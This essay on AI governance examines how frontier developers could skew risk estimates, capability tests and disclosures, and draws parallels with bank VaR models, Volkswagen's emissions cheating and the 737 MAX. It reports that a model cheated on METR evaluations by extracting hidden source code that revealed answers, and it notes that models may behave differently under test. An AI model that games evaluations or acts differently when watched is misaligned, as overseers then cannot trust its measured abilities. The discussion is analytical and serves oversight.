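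METR doubted that employees could answer such questions accurately, based on its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. In the 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. They overestimated what AI could do, so employees' misjudgements don't always favour the company.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not think the published evidence established it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The flaws in Anthropic's survey mostly favoured the company, but it shared the survey's questions and follow-ups with an outside critic, which suggests that it did not rig the survey.

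A developer that used simulated experts would have even more control over the answers. Jackson and colleagues warn that the results depend on the model's training data, and that AI systems would be estimating the danger of systems much like themselves. The wording of the instructions also affects the results, so a developer could keep rewriting the instructions until the simulated panel's risk estimates fell.

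### Tests and effort

A model's test score depends on the conditions of the test, and it often improves when the model has better tools, clearer instructions or more time. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. A developer has much less reason to do this well for a test of dangerous abilities than for a coding test whose results it will advertise.

Two organisations can get very different scores from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable, so the gap may come from different testing conditions rather than a lack of effort. An outsider can't tell how much of the gap comes from testing conditions without knowing exactly how each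 organisation ran the test.

The measured risk also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Both figures are valid. Testing a single attempt is appropriate for an attacker who has only one chance, but several should be allowed if the person could try again and recognise a good result. Google DeepMind's correction raised the score, whereas a company trying to hide a danger would want to lower it.

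Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, so even a careful test can understate what they would do in ordinary use.

### One measurement with three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR counted such cases:

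| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. If a regulation required extra safeguards above 40 hours, roughly a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the three scoring rules.

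None of the three rules is obviously right. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the work. The model might still be able to do it, though, and someone worried about hacking might consider finding the answer key a dangerous skill in itself. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with weeks of programming for finding a shortcut. Discarding the cases where the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

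A time horizon measures capability, not risk. METR disclosed all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. But a developer with the same data could have published only the 11.3-hour figure, citing METR's standard method, without saying anything false.

### Credit for safeguards

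Developers used to argue that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Since 2025, several of them have said that their best models might have such abilities in biology, so their claims of safety depend more on safeguards. An estimate that includes safeguards has roughly this form:

risk with safeguards = risk without safeguards × share of attacks that get through

If a model would add a risk of 60 in 100,000 without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 95 percent of attacks, the remaining risk is 3 in 100,000. If they stop only 80 percent, the remaining risk is 12 in 100,000. If the limit is 10 in 100,000, the developer's choice of test attacks could determine whether the model passes.

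It also matters whether the 95 percent refers to attempts or attackers. If a filter stops 95 percent of attempts, and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A developer could accurately report that it blocks 95 percent of attempts, even though most attackers who tried 20 times would succeed at least once. Banning users after a few suspicious requests could stop some of these attackers, so a fair estimate would account for both repeated attempts and bans.

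*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could do after stealing the model or breaking its protections, while results with them show whether those protections work. If a company publishes only the second kind, readers can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or from a filter that someone may soon defeat.

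No frontier developer is publicly known to have deliberately exaggerated its safeguards to meet a risk limit. Honest overestimates are a harder problem, because a developer can test only the attacks it thinks of, while real attackers keep looking for new ones.

### The lowest of five estimates

A company can get a low risk figure from honest analysts by choosing among their estimates. Suppose a model's true risk is three times the limit, and independent estimates scatter around the true risk with a standard deviation of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, so that about two thirds of them fall between a tenth of the true risk and ten times it.

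An estimate passes if it is less than a third of the true risk. Since log₁₀ 3 is about 0.48, it has to fall at least 0.48 standard deviations below the truth. On a normal curve, this happens about 32 percent of the time. If the company commissions five estimates, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.32)^5 ≈ 0.85

A single estimate falls under the limit 32 percent of the time, but the lowest of five does so 85 percent of the time. The lowest of the five is typically about a fifth of the limit, so the model would appear to pass comfortably. If the company had to report the median of the five, the model would pass only about 19 percent of the time.

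Better methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. If estimates scattered by a factor of three instead of ten, a single estimate would pass 16 percent of the time, and the lowest of five would pass 58 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes the analysts make independent mistakes. If all five use the same data and risk model, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the company will gain less by asking more analysts.

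A developer can ask for a second estimate in good faith. If a model's true risk is a third of the limit, a single estimate will still put it over the limit 32 percent of the time. A developer that suspects such an error has good reason to ask again, but it should publish both estimates.

Companies have used this kind of selection to improve their positions in a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The site's policy let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that a company could gain even when the versions were identical. These companies wanted high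 scores, but a developer could use the same selection to get a low risk estimate.

### Control over what is published

Companies can also choose which results to publish in a model card, the document that describes a model and its tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", in which a company appears safe by publishing measures that do little to make anyone safer. This argument about incentives is not evidence that a particular company hid a result.

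An outside review doesn't help if the company can suppress it. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and said that OpenAI's review didn't lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

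Anthropic likewise had a general right to veto METR's review of its February risk report. It evidently didn't use the veto to protect itself, since it let METR publish a critical review without redactions. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a suppressed review easier to notice. In a separate pilot, the companies couldn't block METR's industry-wide publication, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR considered this an improvement but said the pilot still wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

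### Timing

The date of an assessment determines which version of the model and which incidents it includes, so a company that knew of a damaging incident could set the cutoff just before it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, that such a gap before publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Every report needs a cutoff, and there is no evidence that Anthropic chose this one to leave something out.

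An outside review may also arrive too late to affect a release. METR began its official review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been on the market for about three months. The review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then. METR also based its agreement partly on what hadn't happened since Opus 4.6 was released, evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release it.

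### Staying under a compute threshold

A developer may not need a favourable estimate if its model falls below the law's compute threshold. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes several ways to build a capable model with relatively little training. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 4 × 10^25. The smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability, but its own training is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

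SB 53 does not make clear whether the compute used to train a larger model counts toward the total for a model distilled from it. The law adds later fine-tuning and other modifications to the original training run, so a company can't escape coverage by pruning a covered model (removing the parts that matter least). But a distilled model is arguably a new model, not a modification of an old one. New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models until the March 2026 amendments removed that provision and adopted California's wording.

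The company in this example would still be a frontier developer, because it trained the large model. A competitor that trained its own model on the large model's answers might never cross the threshold.

Developers can also shift computation from training to use. Many newer models work through a problem at length before they answer, and thresholds based on training computation don't count that work. In the simulated network attack, for example, a larger token budget improved results without further training. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall under different rules because one needed more training and the other needs more computation for each answer.

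Companies have ordinary reasons to do all this, since small models are cheaper to run. No developer is publicly known to have limited a model's training to avoid one of these laws. The threshold can also be too broad. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, and many of them may pose no catastrophic risk.

### Proven and suspected manipulation

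The closest thing to a proven case of a frontier developer manipulating test results involves exaggerated ability. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the published results for the company's Llama 4 model had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was a senior insider with little to gain from inventing this, though he was leaving on bad terms. If he is right, no single model had all the abilities that the combined results suggested.

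There is no publicly known admission or official finding that a developer manipulated an estimate of catastrophic risk. This is only weak evidence that developers' estimates are honest, because laws like SB 53 set no numerical risk limit, so developers have had little reason to fake a number. Regulators have had such limits for longer in banking, car emissions and aircraft certification, and they have proven cases of manipulation in those fields.

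In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The claim remains unproven, but if it is true, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

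OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the new model's safety report. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked this ability.

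The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure of this, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Calvin, Encode's general counsel, didn't find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but the company interpreted the rule, chose the tests and judged the results itself, and each decision favoured release. It should at least have clarified the rule before it had a model whose release depended on the answer. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

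METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol is different because the uncertainty was real and METR showed how much the result depended on its choice. Disclosing this is the best sign outsiders have that uncertainty is real, since a company that wanted to mislead would gain nothing by publishing the less favourable figures.

### What discourages manipulation

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements gives developers a reason to be careful, but the penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the act's heaviest duties, takes in about $42 million a month. If a high risk estimate delayed a product that brings in a tenth of that, each month of delay would cost it $4.2 million in revenue. A one-in-ten chance of a single maximum penalty would cost it only $100,000 on average. Several violations could bring the total into the millions,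 as Nolan notes, but someone would first have to discover them.

Kasirzadeh identified a related gap in the companies' own policies, which had no adequate way to hold a developer accountable for classifying a dangerous model as safe (a false negative).

Employees are more likely than regulators to know about a risk estimate that the company discarded. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act. Manipulation that requires several people to keep quiet is therefore risky for a company. But a whistleblower has much less to report when one manager makes a favourable choice for a plausible technical reason.

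Lawsuits can cost far more than SB 53's penalties. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of ignoring internal and external safety warnings and putting children at great risk. Alger (2026), in *OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman Accused of Prioritizing Profit Over Safety*, reported that the complaint includes four counts of deceptive or unfair trade practices and two of violating product liability law, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The allegations concern a consumer product rather than a catastrophic risk estimate, but they show how ignored warnings can later become evidence against a company.

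State officials have also used consumer law after a security failure. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that a group of attorneys general believed OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Such laws don't require 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage before officials can act.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make a company less candid. If a developer's own analysts estimate a high risk and an attack follows, the victims' lawyers will want to show the estimate to a jury. The developer may therefore prefer not to estimate the risk, or not to put the estimate in writing. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised a similar concern, that companies without legal protection may suppress information about dangers they haven't yet fixed.

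Concern for reputation best deters false claims when outsiders can check them. If a company understates the abilities of a model it sells to the public, thousands of users may find out within days, and customers and investors may then doubt the company's other claims. If only the company's employees can use a model, outsiders may have nothing to compare with the published estimate.

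## Manipulated measurements in banking, car emissions and aircraft certification

Large banks, carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have long produced the figures that regulators use to decide how to treat them, and all three industries have had scandals over this. Investigators have published internal emails and court admissions, and researchers have analysed records of hundreds of thousands of loans, so the evidence of manipulation is much better than any that exists for AI.

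### Value at risk

A bank has to fund part of its business with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital, because borrowed money is cheaper. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the rules on how much capital banks need. Since the 1990s, it has let large banks use their own models to calculate the amount required for the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade.

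These models estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of $10 million. One day in 100 falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the VaR is $23.3 million. The basic rule scales this up to ten days and multiplies it by three:

23.3 × √10 × 3 ≈ $221 million

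If the bank assumed a standard deviation of $8 million, it would need only $177 million of capital, a fifth less. It could reach the lower figure without falsifying anything, because it chooses how many years of past prices to use, how to weight them, and how closely to assume different assets move together. VaR also doesn't measure how large the loss could be on the hundredth day, so a loss of $24 million and a loss of $2 billion would each count as one day on which losses exceeded VaR.

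### Counting the bad days

Supervisors check VaR by backtesting, which compares past estimates with actual results. They count exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more than its VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days.

| Zone | Exceptions in a year | Multiplier | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | None |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | The bank has to show that its model is sound |
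| Red | 10 or more | 4 | The supervisor may suspend the model |

If the true standard deviation is $10 million and the bank assumes $8 million, it will have about eight exceptions a year. It will stay in the green zone only about one year in ten, so one year of results is enough to catch most banks that understate their risk by a fifth. An honest bank will leave the green zone through bad luck about one year in ten.

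The penalty deters understatement less well than the test detects it. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75. If a bank reports only 80% of its true risk, its effective multiplier is then 3.75 × 0.8 = 3, so it ends up with the same capital that an honest bank would have held all along. Apart from extra scrutiny, it is penalised only if it also corrects its model.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks take advantage of this when capital is scarce. It used 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But they averaged only 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009, so their risk estimates were too high before the financial crisis and far too low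 during it.

Because prices may have moved more in the crisis than anyone expected, the researchers compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. Greater risk-taking can't explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still have one exception per 100 days. The researchers estimate that a bank in this position understates its VaR by about 20 percent.

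One innocent explanation is that the banks hit hardest by the crisis also had the worst models. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank just inside the green zone has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank already heading for the yellow zone has less to lose from another exception. Banks on the yellow side averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 on the green side. This fits the theory, but the link with falling equity is better evidence, because there were only 24 observations on the yellow side and a bank with several recent exceptions may just have a poor model.

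### Two estimates for one borrower

Under rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, a large bank could use its own model to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank had to hold against the loan.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted the new model-based approach. Those 45 moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. During this transition, two banks could lend to the same company while only one of them had to hold more capital if it reported a higher chance of default. Both banks were estimating the same company's chance of default, so their estimates should have been similar.

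For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected capital requirements. Correcting a typical estimate by that much would raise the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The shortfall was largest for the loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of borrowers defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates for all the loans under the new approach, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent.

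The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that the people who set the rates knew about risks that the reported estimates left out.

Supervisors had approved every model, but they examined the models one at a time and didn't have the interest rates. The problem was also mostly in new loans, so supervisors would not have seen a sudden drop in the estimates for existing ones.

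Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud, and they consider several other explanations. One is that a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer that company the best terms and win its business. A bank's loans would then disproportionately be ones whose risk its model had underestimated, even if nobody intended to mislead the supervisor. This resembles a developer picking the lowest of five risk estimates, except that the selection results from competition between banks. But the interest rates on the loans make it unlikely that innocent mistakes explain everything.

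Plosser and Santos (2018) found similar evidence in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*. When banks lent jointly to the same borrower, those with less capital reported lower risk estimates.

### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase halved the reported VaR of a portfolio by changing the model used to calculate it. The portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. It consisted of credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out if companies default. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), traders increased the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. In January, the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits for four days. Staff reported the breach to senior managers, including the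 chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

The office's analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated the risk. While the breach continued, the bank hurriedly adopted a new model without the approval it should have obtained from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The portfolio's VaR immediately fell by 50 percent, which ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk. By the end of the year, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

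GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reported that JPMorgan's own task force blamed operational errors in the new model. The model did depend on manual data entry and contain mistakes in its formulas, and the bank withdrew it on 10 May. But those errors don't explain why the bank adopted the model so hastily during a breach.

Other evidence from the Senate investigation makes the innocent explanation harder to believe. In February, another measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but the office's staff dismissed the figure as "garbage". In March, the office's chief quantitative analyst proposed dividing its positions between two capital formulas in whatever way produced the lowest total capital requirement. He called the division "a matter of labeling". A colleague advised him not to put such things in email. The bank let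 him choose the initial division on this basis, but each position then had to stay under the formula he had assigned it to.

The press exposed the trades in April, before the regulator acted. The OCC had received reports of many of the breaches, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, and one of its officials agreed at a Senate hearing that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag. In 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators.

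### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the "output floor", the total that determines a bank's required capital can't fall below 72.5 percent of the total under the regulators' standard formulas. If the standard formulas require €100 million of capital and a bank's models give €50 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025.

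A supervisor can apply the floor without proving that any estimate is wrong. But a bank with safe loans has to hold more capital than it needs, and a bank whose honest estimate is €90 million can still report €72.5 million.

In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) see advantages in simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, regardless of their risk. A bank can't lower that requirement by underestimating risk, but it can replace safe assets with riskier and more profitable ones without needing more capital. The earliest Basel rules had a similar weakness because they put assets into a few broad groups. Regulators turned to banks' own models partly to correct this weakness.

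### Volkswagen's test mode

Carmakers in the United States test their own models in a laboratory and submit the results to the EPA, which repeats some of the tests. The car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, so manufacturers know what the test will involve. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but its engineers couldn't design an engine that met the strict limit on nitrogen oxides and would also attract enough buyers.

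Instead, they wrote software that detected when a car was being tested. It used signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car is on rollers. The software let the emission controls work fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions in 2013, though they weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid them to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the standard was achievable and the equipment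 wasn't at fault. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software that falsified emissions tests. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three crimes in the United States, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. This was fraud, because the software's only purpose was to produce a false measurement.

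Much of the gap between laboratory and road emissions in Europe came from conduct that was lawful or at least legally disputed. The same research group found that new cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9 percent in 2001 and 42 percent in 2015. Carmakers exploited a lenient test, for example by preparing the test cars specially. Several also turned down their cars' nitrogen oxide controls in cool weather, claiming that this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled against software that did this for most of the year.

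In 2017 the EU added a road test for nitrogen oxides that was much harder to cheat than the laboratory test, but it initially let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The change probably still reduced pollution, because many diesel cars had been emitting several times the limit.

Carmakers soon had a reason to overstate their carbon dioxide emissions. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline, so a higher baseline would make the targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission found that carmakers were declaring emissions that averaged about 4.5 percent above what they had measured.

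### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically by moving part of the tail. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered the software repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

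The limit of one failure in a billion flight hours applies only to failures that the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category with a limit of one in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times looser. The rules also forbid a design in which any single failure can be catastrophic, so Boeing could not have let one sensor trigger MCAS if it had classified the failure as catastrophic. According to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators, the lower classification meant that Boeing did not have to do some of the more rigorous analyses, including a fault tree.

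Boeing chose that category because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement of the tail, but not to the sensor failure that might cause it. On the real flights, that failure also set off several other warnings, which made it harder for the crews to understand what was happening.

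Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. The final version could move the tail surface 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as the original, and could activate at low speeds. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had received information about the software in fragments. The panel thought the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its technical staff had known the details.

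The four-second assumption was a mistake, but the Indonesian investigators found that it followed industry guidelines at the time. Even if Boeing made the assumption in good faith, the company benefited a great deal from it, because airlines wanted a new 737 that their pilots could fly without costly simulator training.

Other conduct is much harder to excuse. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation, and had called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew this, and none told the agency. The committee also published a 2013 Boeing record containing a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact".

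In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud the following year. The admission concerned training, so it doesn't establish that Boeing knowingly put the failure in the wrong category.

The FAA could have prevented the second 737 MAX crash. In December 2018, it estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash.

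The corrected software compares readings from two sensors and can't activate repeatedly for the same event. In December 2020, Congress restricted the FAA's power to delegate reviews of critical systems to manufacturers. The agency must check the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates a review.

### What carries over to AI

In each of these cases, outsiders eventually had something to compare with the company's figure:

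| Company's figure | What exposed it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's VaR | Daily losses | About a year |
| A borrower's chance of default | Actual defaults and other banks' estimates | A few years |
| A car's emissions in the laboratory | Emissions on the road | A few days of driving |
| The severity of an MCAS failure | Two crashes | Less than two years in service |
| The yearly chance of an AI catastrophe | Nothing comparable | Possibly never |

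Banks' main safeguard against low risk estimates, a penalty that applies only after bad outcomes, would do little to deter low estimates of catastrophic AI risk. The study by Begley and colleagues covers 497 quarters, or roughly 31,000 trading days, while an AI regulator hopes never to observe a single catastrophe. A few years without a disaster provide almost no evidence about whether an estimate was right.

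Backtesting can still be useful for events that happen often. Before releasing a model, a developer could predict how often users will get past its safeguards, and a regulator could check the prediction within weeks. But a developer that accurately predicts minor misuse may still be badly wrong about rare attacks. Similarly, the banks' models produced very few exceptions in the five years before the financial crisis and then failed during it.

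The Volkswagen case is most relevant to capability tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to program the car to recognise a test, whereas an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. Road measurements exposed the manipulation because researchers could obtain ordinary cars and drive them in conditions that Volkswagen hadn't chosen. Outsiders can similarly run tests the developer hasn't seen on a model sold to the public, but not on one that only the company's staff can use.

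The German loan study suggests a way to detect understated risk without waiting for a catastrophe. Its clearest comparison was between risk estimates for the same borrower made by banks with different incentives. A regulator could similarly ask every developer to estimate the risk of the same hypothetical model, and check whether developers give lower estimates when they have a similar model waiting for release. With only a handful of frontier developers, a single comparison would prove little, but a company that gave the lowest estimate on dozens of questions would need to explain why. A regulator could also look for an equivalent of the study's interest rates, such as the losses a developer describes to its insurers. If those are much larger than the losses in its safety report, one of the two documents is probably wrong.

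JPMorgan's change of model should also have raised suspicion before the portfolio lost billions, because the bank made the change while it was over a limit, and the reported risk halved even though the portfolio was growing. A regulator could notice the same pattern at an AI developer without knowing which method was better. The output floor also works without data on outcomes, but it requires a standard formula. AI has no such formula, so the nearest equivalent would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a capability threshold, however low the developer's estimate of the risk.

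Companies in all of these industries already stood to gain a lot of money from a lower figure, so the cases are better evidence of what might happen under a numerical risk limit for AI than of what developers are doing now. They also don't show that every company cheats, since the BMW mostly met the standard and the banks' reports were too cautious for most of the years studied.

The 737 MAX is the closest parallel to AI, because Boeing had to judge the danger before any accident. Its classification of the failure determined how much scrutiny the software received, just as a developer's judgement that a model is below a capability threshold determines which safeguards it needs. Both judgements can also depend on how quickly people will react. A developer might assume that its staff would notice a dangerous user within an hour and block the account. A regulator can test that by staging an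 attack without warning the staff. Boeing's simulator test in 2012 similarly showed that a trained pilot might need more than ten seconds to react.

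## Safeguards against manipulation

The best evidence that a safeguard can stop companies from shaping their own figures comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant hires and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

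### The experiment in Gujarat

The existing system had strict rules. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

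The researchers randomly selected 233 of the experiment's 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

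Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. They found that 29 percent of audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because the regulator was less likely to question them than readings far below it.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, which lowered the rate to about 6 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so it was not simply the result of finding more honest auditors.

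A survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, on average, than the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't separate their effects. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can still bribe better-paid auditors if nobody checks their work. Even if somebody does check, a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business when plants choose them. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other industries.

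Re-checks would work much better for AI capability thresholds than for risk thresholds. A second evaluator can repeat a test of hacking skill, just as a college could repeat a pollution reading within days and learn roughly what the true figure was. But if the evaluator re-estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the regulator has no true figure to compare either estimate with.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

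Neither of the two main federal proposals would adopt the changes that Gujarat tested in choosing and paying auditors.

| | Gujarat's new system | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Researchers, at random | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer, from registered evaluators |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer, under rules still to be written | The developer, but not according to the result |
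| Access | Visits in three seasons of the year | Records, staff and systems | Stronger than in the FRONTIER Act, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI |
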